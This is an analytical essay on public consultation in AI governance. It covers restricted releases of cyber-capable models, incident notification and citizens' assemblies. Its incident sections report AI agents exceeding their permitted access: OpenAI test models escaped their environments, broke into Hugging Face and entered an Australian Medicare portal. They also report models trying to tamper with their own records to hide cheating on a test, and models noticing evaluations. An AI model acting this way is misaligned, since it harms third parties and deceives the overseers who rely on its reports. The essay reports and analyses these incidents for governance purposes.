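The best reason for restricting the releases is that the models were finding flaws faster than people could fix them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported in April that 99% of the serious flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. One of the fixed flaws, a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. By June, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic thought the slowest step was now checking, reporting and repairing them. Willison (2026), a software developer with no part in the programme, accepted that the industry needed time to prepare in his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

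Each extra organisation with access makes a leak of the model more likely. If each one independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of letting a criminal use it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000.

This is a strong argument for limiting access to the model but a much weaker one for limiting consultation, because people can judge whether hospitals should take priority over banks without using the model or learning about any particular flaw. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, and withheld only the details that would have helped an attacker.

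The need for speed is another reason to consult fewer people. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps with no safeguards. If defenders have only a 26-week head start, a ten-week consultation before they get the model would waste more than a third of it. But the consultation could run while the first partners fixed their software. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which was enough time to ask people outside the programme what a public version should refuse to do.

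Consultation is harder in an emergency. If Fable's safeguards had really failed, the Commerce Department could not have held hearings while criminals used the model. But it could still have shown the evidence to Anthropic, which was best placed to say whether the problem was real and to fix it. If even a few hours' delay was too dangerous, officials could have suspended the model that evening and consulted Anthropic the next morning.

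The national security argument applies best to the NSA's test. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a foreign spy agency could learn what the Americans were looking for. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. But examiners can keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark. Even if a public pass mark told spies which models are worth stealing, the loss seems small, since developers advertise their models' cyber scores anyway.

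### What outsiders could reasonably object to

Similar models were treated differently. While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on a test that involved reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, and met little political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. One test cannot show that two models are equally dangerous. Fable's public release might also justify treating it more strictly than GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was limited to selected defenders, but it would not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to a small group.

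Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, which The Decoder links to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The restrictions on GPT-5.6, two weeks after those on Anthropic, are some evidence against a grudge, because they suggest that officials were worried about the capability regardless of who had built it. Nobody outside the government can settle the question while the reasons are secret. This secrecy harms both Anthropic and any honest officials, who have no way to prove that they were fair.

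Partners also gain an advantage over rivals who are left out. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos Preview when most small banks could not, and criminals who find the large bank harder to rob may turn to the small ones. Google was both a launch partner and a major investor in Anthropic. Choosing who gets a powerful tool first favors some companies over others, whatever the intention. The White House nonetheless said in its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune that the framework might entrench the big companies that had helped to shape it.

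When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including small banks. This is a good reason to give maintainers of shared software priority over companies that will mostly protect themselves. But these fixes don't help a hospital that runs custom software from a supplier that has since gone out of business.

Foreigners fared worst, because the June directive's licence requirement covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for a requirement that broad. Yet software abroad has the same flaws. Access to Mythos was a major subject at that month's G7 summit, so some governments could at least ask for it, but any deal they reached would cover few of the organisations that need such tools. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually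 need advanced cyber tools, and the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion were at most about one in a thousand of them.

Few of the people who complained about how officials made these decisions denied that officials should be able to make them. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that favours AI safety rules, called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", but he thought it appropriate for the government to recall dangerous models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress had set out in law. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, didn't want private companies to make such decisions alone.

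### Consulting people without revealing the flaws

One remedy is to give a few representatives the secret evidence. A hospital association, a federation of small banks and a foreign cybersecurity agency could each nominate someone for the government to vet. The representatives could ask why a list of partners included no children's hospitals, and judge the answer. But a representative who has promised secrecy cannot tell her members what she learned or why she agreed to a decision, so they have to trust her. Legislators who oversee intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. Members can trust a representative more easily if they choose her and can replace her, which is not true of an expert the developer hires.

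Officials could hear most of the disagreement about access before there is any secret to protect. They had 60 days to design the August framework, and could have published draft rules for choosing trusted partners and invited comments without mentioning any model. People could have debated, for example, whether to protect the largest number of people or those with the fewest alternatives, which is a question of value. Anthropic estimated that for most of Glasswing's new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure is sensible as a rough guide, but as a minimum it would exclude every hospital in a country of 5 million, even if one attack could close them all.

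The comments would also remain useful, as they did when British nuclear regulators consulted on general limits. A rule such as "maintainers of shared software first, then emergency services" could apply to each new model, so officials would not have to start from nothing when deciding at short notice.

Publishing reasons would help even when there was no time to consult anyone. Just Security's article suggests that the Commerce Department could have described the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models were likely to have the same problem. None of this requires publishing the technique itself. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the department could publish the technical features that make a model subject to export controls, so that all developers would know which thresholds worry the government. Developers would also have to give reasons. Anthropic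 did better than the government at this, publishing a 244-page report on Mythos Preview and naming its main partners, whereas OpenAI did not name the first users of GPT-5.6.

Officials also need to keep a flaw secret only until the software's users have installed the repair. They can then publish whom they consulted, which organisations they turned down and why. An independent reviewer could check whether the excluded organisations suffered more attacks, and whether companies with friends in the government had done unusually well. This would come too late for a hospital that attackers had already shut down, but officials who expect the review have a reason to choose more carefully.

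An organisation that the government leaves off a list has little recourse. By its own terms, the June order creates no rights enforceable in court against the United States. The customer who sued over the Fable directive relied on other laws, and the department withdrew the directive after 18 days, before most lawsuits could have got far. Congress could give excluded organisations a quick appeal to someone outside the agency that chose the list, and make any emergency restriction expire after a few weeks unless officials defended it in public.

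## Who should be told and heard after an incident?

Before a release, a developer can only guess whom its model might harm, but after an incident it can identify and contact some of those people. If the harm is still spreading, though, the developer may not have time to ask what they think. The people most worth hearing also change as the response moves through its stages.

| Stage | What someone has to settle | Whose voice matters most | Why |
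|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | How to stop the harm | Security staff at the developer and the victim | They can act within minutes |
| Notice | Who needs to know, and how soon | People who can still protect themselves | Every day of delay is at their risk |
| Inquiry | What happened and why | Victims with evidence, and investigators the developer doesn't control | The developer has reasons to excuse itself |
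| Remedy | What the developer owes | The people harmed | They know what they lost |
| Decision to resume | Whether the repaired system is safe enough | People exposed to a repeat, or a regulator acting for them | They will bear the next failure |

Outsiders can influence containment before an incident, when a developer writes the rules for it, but nobody should stop to consult them while a model is inside someone else's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such rule, that staff are expected to pause the activity when the most severe kind of alert goes off unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

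A rule like this depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a pause costs it $50,000 in wasted computing time, while letting a real break-in continue would cost it $500,000. If it counts only its own money, it should pause when the chance that the alert is real exceeds 10%. If the break-in would also cost the victim $9.5 million and the developer counts that too, the total loss is $10 million and it should pause when the chance exceeds 0.5%. Possible victims therefore have good reason to want a say in the rule, even though nobody can consult them once an alert comes in.

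### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in by OpenAI's test models before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or was heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff see an agent (a model working on a task by itself) exchange unauthorised messages and reach the internet | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to a cybersecurity test and advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's staff on call |
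| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs | The public |

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whom to accuse, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files their models had left behind, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing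 with the attack, and it recognised other traces, according to OpenAI's technical report. Each company had evidence that the other needed, which is a practical reason to talk to victims early, whatever one thinks of the all-affected principle.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The worse delay came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. People outside OpenAI could not challenge the advice of 27 June because they didn't know about it. If developers had to report near misses as well as harm, an outsider might have asked why the test was still running two weeks before the break-in.

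Several organisations then investigated. Hugging Face published its own technical post-mortem in July (Fortune, 2026), so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's version. OpenAI examined its own systems with outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, whom it had retained to assist its lawyers. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, investigated what the models had done and published a separate report.

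According to OpenAI, METR and Redwood examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI itself was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings. An outside investigator would have been especially useful for that part, because it was where OpenAI had the most reason to be lenient.

### Who decided that training could resume?

OpenAI decided what to pause and when to resume. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its findings on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

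Anyone who learned the details from the August reports therefore had two days to object, and no official way to do it. OpenAI had at least used METR and Redwood's work in its own analysis, so it knew what they had found when it made its decision. According to its technical report, the investigation and repairs went through its usual safety bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart and who coordinates notice to affected parties "where appropriate", but it did not promise to consult those parties.

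Hugging Face would have been worth consulting about the new controls, because its engineers had seen the attack from the victim's side and might have spotted a gap. It didn't need a veto, because a victim may also be the developer's customer or competitor, and the next victim may be someone else.

By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded that an agent had entered an Australian government health website. OpenAI still had not told the Australians when the large training run restarted on 28 August, so this other victim could not have commented beforehand.

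### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline, much of it from emails and text messages that a minister later released.

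| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Who knew or was heard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | Nobody reads it that day |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | The agency's security team |
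| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | The agency |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies | Central government |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | Members of parliament and the public |
| 10 November | The government publishes a review's recommendations | The public |
| 23 November | The minister releases almost 100 pages of correspondence | Parliament and the public |

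The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently did not notice the break-in for about 54 days, then knew about it for the other 29 without disclosing it. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward to about 15 August, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days.

At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Waiting has some merit, because a vague warning can send a victim's staff on a long and pointless search, and people who receive many false alarms learn to ignore them. This is a real concern, given that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide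 of incidents involving its agents.

But a developer that waits uses up time that other people may need to respond. It can send a short warning, state what it doesn't know yet, and correct it later. OpenAI did this in the Hugging Face case, where it updated its public statement to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such changes as long as the organisation dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when.

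Notification matters most to victims who cannot detect an intrusion themselves. Hugging Face detected its attacker itself, but Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The organisations with the weakest security therefore depend most on the developer's honesty, and they may also be the slowest to act on a warning.

The email also went to the wrong place. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. That works well for ordinary software flaws. In July, OpenAI had told the software company JFrog about a flaw in its product within a day or so of finding evidence that agents had exploited it. But when an AI system enters a government website without anyone directing it to, ministers and regulators need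 to know, as well as whoever repairs the server.

Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in September, a week before the government formally heard about the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then. With a contact list agreed in advance, telling the government would not have depended on whether he knew.

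OpenAI says it now notifies victims first and investigates with them afterwards. It told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

If the agent saw none of their records, Medicare's patients could have done nothing useful with a letter from OpenAI. OpenAI owed them public notice instead, because as citizens they help elect the people responsible for Medicare's security. Telling the government did not guarantee that notice. The released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to, so officials had their own reasons to control the timing.

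### Inquiry and remedy in Australia

The government ordered a "rapid review" in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the bodies that ran it: the prime minister's department, the national cybersecurity coordinator, the Office of AI, the country's electronic intelligence agency, its AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Including Services Australia was sensible because it had the evidence, but awkward because its staff had not seen OpenAI's email for a day and a half. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but released neither the findings nor the report, so the public could not check whether the agencies had been hard on themselves.

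The parliamentary committee was better placed to hold people to account. Its 12 members came from rival parties and included independents. OpenAI had not chosen any of them, and they questioned Kwon in public. They got an apology and an explanation. The government's own delays became public later, and only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence.

Neither inquiry seems likely to affect OpenAI much. Head Topics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences, and that the federal police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach as minor. Hugging Face did report a crime, but according to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive later said that OpenAI had intended no harm, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

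Victims can forgive only their own losses. Hugging Face can forgive OpenAI for the weekends its engineers lost, but not on behalf of customers whose accounts the agents misused. Likewise, a prime minister can't decide for a patient how much a leak of her records would matter. Someone should ask such customers and patients separately, at least when they have lost something.

### Whom the law requires developers to tell

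The European Union and California already require developers to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The European Code of Practice has the most detailed deadlines.

| Rules | Who must be told | How soon | Must the developer tell the people harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The same | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |
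| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | 72 hours | No |

The deadlines are less strict than they look because they start only when the developer learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred. They also apply only to incidents that fit a definition, and the Medicare case fits badly. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to evade its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that read some statistics files probably did none of these, so OpenAI could have waited its 29 days without breaking California's rule.

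The Hugging Face breach is a more borderline case. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to tamper with their own records to hide that they were cheating on the test. The developer is the first to judge whether this increased the risk of a catastrophe enough to count.

The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach would fit both cases better. But the Act may well not cover a research model the developer never offered in Europe, and even if it did, OpenAI would have sent its report on Medicare to the EU rather than to the Australian government.

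All these rules rely on the regulator to warn whoever needs warning. That is reasonable if the victims are unknown or if the developer's message would cause panic, but less so when the developer knows which organisation its agent entered and can write to it directly. European data protection law already requires an organisation that loses control of personal data to tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A similar duty for AI incidents would have covered Services Australia on the day OpenAI identified it.

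Outsiders have a small part in the reporting systems. California must let members of the public report incidents, and it will publish an anonymized summary each year, but it exempts the individual reports from its public records law. Secrecy may make developers more candid, but it also means a hospital may never learn that a model was inside its network unless somebody chooses to tell it.

Australia has not yet written a rule on reporting AI incidents. The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, lists six obligations under consideration, including promptly notifying the government of incidents and having models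 independently assessed. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

Head Topics says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection can make reporting cheaper than concealment. Suppose concealing a breach carries a $10 million fine, but the authorities would discover only one concealed breach in ten. Concealment then costs $1 million on average, so a developer that cared only about money would report the breach only if doing so cost less than that. The government can encourage reporting by raising the fine for concealment or lowering the fine after an honest report. Neither change should affect compensation, because the victim's loss is the same whether or not the developer reports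 the breach.

### Can a right to object later replace being asked first?

Nobody can consult everyone before a decision, and some people learn how it affects them only afterwards. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, defend a right to challenge decisions at that point, but they don't want it to replace public participation. They worry that consultations run by companies leave people out and keep inconvenient questions off the agenda. People with a right to object can raise those questions themselves, and a company that expects objections has a reason to consider the questions beforehand.

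Hearing objections after an incident has some advantages over consulting people beforehand, and could perhaps replace some of that consultation. Only people with a complaint need to take part, and they already know what went wrong. A citizen whom OpenAI had consulted in April would have had to imagine a group of test agents attacking another company, and she might well have dismissed the idea.

Cohen and Suzor say this kind of challenge requires people to be able to organise, power to be divided among several bodies, and information to be available from sources other than the company. Australia did fairly well on the last two, because a senator could demand documents and a committee could question executives. The Hugging Face case was weaker. METR and Redwood reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI had arranged for them to be there. Cohen and Suzor argue that groups representing the public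 should not have to depend entirely on invitations.

They also note that a check inside a company can be fragile. In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. The board had not given those people clear and persuasive reasons, so the decision looked arbitrary. Directors who wanted to keep a training run switched off after an incident would face similar pressure, and would need to make a much better public case.

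Courts have trouble with disputes over AI incidents. A plaintiff usually has to show that the developer caused her loss, which is hard if a criminal used one of several similar models. If the likely damages are small, no lawyer will take the case. A court also needs a rule to enforce, and Cohen and Suzor note that making it easier to sue achieves little without limits on AI that a judge can apply. If a developer chooses its own risk limit and keeps to it, people who think that limit is far too loose may have nothing to sue over. Somebody still has to set an enforceable limit and decide whom to consult about it.

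Success can also take years. Cohen and Suzor give the example of robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Fully exposing it took complaints, press coverage, a whistleblower, a class action, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission, though the recipients could at least get money back.

Objecting afterwards works best for harm that somebody will notice, can trace to the developer and can put right. The Medicare breach was easy to put right, but Australia might never have noticed it. An epidemic would certainly be noticed, but it could not be undone. The hypothetical release described earlier had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. If that happened and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer would owe $10 billion, which many companies could not pay. But the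 expected cost is only $1 million a year, which a large company might accept.

People killed in an incident cannot bring a case, so those who might be killed would need to object before the release. In some countries, a court would refuse to hear them because they could not yet show a concrete injury.

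## Can a citizens' assembly speak for those affected?

A court may refuse to hear people whom a model has not yet harmed, and a developer can't interview billions of them. A citizens' assembly is one way around both problems. It gives a small group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, the time and information to consider a question most people can't study for themselves. Irish assemblies have considered abortion, and French assemblies have considered climate change and assisted dying. Claudia Chwalisz (2024), who has helped governments design assemblies, says researchers have documented almost 800 examples of this kind of process.

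### From a lottery to a recommendation

In 2024 Taiwan held an assembly on scam advertisements that used AI to impersonate famous people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, describes on her website how the members were chosen. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done. Thousands of people volunteered, and a second lottery picked 447 of them to match the country's demographics.

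The second lottery normally uses quotas. If a fifth of adults are over 65, the organisers stop drawing people over 65 once about 89 of the 447 seats have gone to that age group.

The members then hear evidence. Organisers usually invite people with a direct interest in the result and experts who disagree with one another, and let the members question them. Facilitators try to stop a few confident speakers from dominating. In Taiwan, the members met online in 44 groups of about ten. Software helped run the discussions and combined the proposals the same day, but Tang explains in a transcript on archive.tw that members had to persuade the other nine people in their group before an idea could go further.

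Finally, the assembly makes recommendations, and its sponsor should answer each one in public and explain any refusal. About 85% of the Taiwanese members agreed that the law should label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms pay for losses from fake ones, and slow down online services that didn't comply. According to Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, the government published draft laws two months after the assembly met, and the legislature had passed them two months later.

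Tang also says there are "just no deepfake ads anymore" on Taiwanese social media. That is a sweeping claim from the former head of the ministry that ran the assembly. It is hard to know how different the law would have been without the assembly, since few people defend fraud. Still, unlike many sponsors, Taiwan's government acted on the assembly's answer, and did so within months.

### What a sample represents

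The 447 members represented Taiwan by resembling its population, not by being elected as legislators are. If they were a fair sample, their conclusions are a good estimate of what the whole population would have concluded after hearing the same evidence. In a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that assemblies of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to reach the same conclusion, so choosing people by lot mainly saves time.

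Whether a citizens' assembly can speak for those affected depends on who volunteers. Suppose half the population is worried about AI. If 4% of worried people volunteer when invited, and 1% of the others do, 80% of volunteers will be worried. Quotas for age and region will hardly change that. The organisers can add a quota for opinions, as Britain's climate assembly did in 2020, but they need to know beforehand which opinions matter.

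A fair lottery also ignores how much people have at stake. Suppose the town of 100,000 people from the earlier example is in a country of 50 million. An assembly of 150 has a 74% chance of including nobody from the town, even though the residents would bear nearly all the risk. Anyone who thinks influence should be proportional to stake will find this unacceptable. Organisers could reserve seats for the town, but they would then be deciding whose stakes deserve extra seats. I think it is better to invite residents as witnesses, so that every member hears from them and the assembly remains a fair sample of the country.

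Chwalisz points out in *Citizens' Assemblies*, an episode of the Denizen podcast, that assembly members, unlike politicians, can't be re-elected, so they don't have to think about the next election or raise campaign money. But this also means that voters can't punish them. A member who recommends a reckless limit on risk may never have to defend it. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to someone voters can remove.

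An assembly is more informative than Rawls's imagined choosers, because its members are real people who can surprise the organisers. But someone who was not invited has not agreed to anything, and if she objects to the result, telling her that a person of her age and region voted for it does not answer her objection.

### A stag hunt between governments

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for years that lotteries should take over much of the role of elections. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge writes that Landemore's book *Open Democracy* puts ordinary citizens at the centre of government in place of elected politicians. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers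 and national governments.

Landemore and Tang begin with the reason developers give for not slowing down, that a rival would overtake them. American companies fear one another, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. Landemore and Tang compare both contests to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others get nothing. All of them would prefer to share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

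Some invented numbers show why doubt matters. Suppose each government values a shared slowdown at 10, racing ahead at 4 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. A government that thinks there is a 30% chance of its rival slowing down expects only 3 from slowing down itself, so it races. At 50% it expects 5 and slows down. Evidence that raises its estimate above 40% is therefore enough to make it slow down without being forced.

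Landemore and Tang conclude that the solution is assurance rather than coercion. This requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness all sides believe. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would help with verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators the developers bring in, especially when those evaluators test models against the developers' own thresholds.

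The argument fails if a government thinks a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 12 instead of 4, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Donald Trump seems to see the contest this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." An assembly would have to change that belief as well as reassure him about China.

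Even in a true stag hunt, evaluators would have to check whether a company had slowed down, because an assembly could not. The assembly could contribute a limit that neither government had written. But each government would still have to believe that the other's citizens had spoken freely, which would be hard to guarantee for members living under censorship.

### Who would convene it, and with what force

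In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described a broader global process in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do and what it should never do. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, so this could produce a draft within months. Next, people would discuss the questions with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft.

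Tang's approach in Taiwan starts from a harm people already know about. She says officials there talk about organised fraud rather than future human extinction, and ask the public to agree quickly on remedies. She also wants co-operatives, charities and other organisations outside government and ordinary business to audit AI systems, because no ministry can watch millions of AI agents.

| Proposal | What people would decide | Who would convene it | What force the result would have |
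|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang, September | The pace of frontier AI | A body independent of developers and governments | Assurance that rivals will keep to the same pace |
| Landemore, August | What AI is for, and what it must never do | AI companies first, then the United Nations | Moral and political pressure, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Tang's Taiwanese model | Remedies for a present harm | A government ministry | Law, if the legislature agrees |

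Landemore accepts that no court would enforce the result of her global process. She expects governments to respect it partly because those that refused could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. But the countries that control most of the chips would have to impose that penalty, and those countries most need persuading to respect the result.

The first stage worries me more. A billion chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. The town in the earlier example would barely be represented, because hardly anyone there uses the model that endangers it. Landemore admits the sample may be unrepresentative, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. They did, but it took a very long time, and the later stages of her plan would happen only if there were time for them.

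AI systems may also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed. She proposes letting people check and correct the AI summaries at the second stage.

Other proposals would give the public more power. Frazier (2026) suggests in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that a council of 100 randomly selected people choose the constitutions of AI models, the documents that describe how the models should behave. The American government would use its purchasing to enforce the council's choice. This would depend less on a developer's goodwill, although a company with enough private customers could refuse. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and proposes a global assembly combined with public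 ownership stakes in powerful AI companies.

### When developers asked the public

AI developers have sought public input several times, mostly between 2022 and 2024. Few of these exercises were full citizens' assemblies, and they covered different topics.

| Exercise | People | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Discussed options in small online groups | Two forums on generative AI |
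| OpenAI's risk ranking, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Compared statements about AI safety | A report that OpenAI had agreed to answer |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on rules for a model | A test model, and one rule in a later product |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | 10 teams | Tried out ways of gathering public views | A permanent team at OpenAI |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Discussed how chatbots should treat users | No standing forum |

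The exercise on ranking risks came closest to the subject of thresholds. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran it over two weeks in June 2023 and described it in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of completing a sentence about what they wanted to "make sure" of in making AI safe for the public. They could also add their own. Software then ranked the statements by how often people preferred them to others.

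According to the Citizens Foundation, whose members took an interest in the project's tools, the final pool had 136 statements, and participants had written 44 of them, including all of the top five. Each person saw only a small fraction of the 9,180 possible pairs of statements, but 1,000 people together could produce a usable ranking.

The participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any particular danger. They also worried about relying too much on technology that nobody understands. The report recommended that developers test for this overreliance and monitor what their models do after release. These suggestions are useful, but a ranking of concerns isn't enough to set a limit on risk. Someone who ranks misuse first might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, while someone who ranks it tenth might accept only 1 in a million.

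Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further in the same year by training a model on rules that members of the public had chosen. Landemore reports that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own rules. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from this exercise. The public had therefore slightly changed how a real product behaved.

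OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. It then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work, according to an OpenAI Forum event page. In 2025 the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and said it had revised parts of the document in response. Landemore, who advised the original grants programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

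Meta's forums involved the most discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which usually asks people the same questions before and after they talk, helped run the first one. The later forums covered questions such as whether a chatbot should be open with its users and how long it should keep their data.

Anthropic has since consulted many more people, but on a narrower range of questions. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts, without public involvement.

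As far as the published accounts show, none of these exercises changed a risk threshold or delayed a release. The organisers did not ask participants how much risk they would accept or whether a particular model should be released, so the exercises could hardly have had either effect. SaferAI later graded the safety frameworks of all three companies and gave each 0% for seeking public guidance on risk tolerance.

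### Participation as cover

Critics suspect that companies hold these exercises to look accountable. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* likens OpenAI's grants programme to "market research masquerading as a public good". It notes that participants could only advise and that the experiments were not connected to the company's main release decisions.

The charge is a little unfair to the grants. OpenAI was paying for experiments with methods, and it would have been foolish to let an untested method decide a release. But the criticism has become stronger with time, because a pilot is supposed to lead to something, and three years later OpenAI was withholding one model and releasing another without any public process for either.

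A company's motives matter less than whether the public could have changed its decision. The Collective Intelligence Project got OpenAI to be a "committed audience", meaning OpenAI agreed to join a discussion of the results and respond to them. This is better than silence, but a developer can keep such a promise without changing anything.

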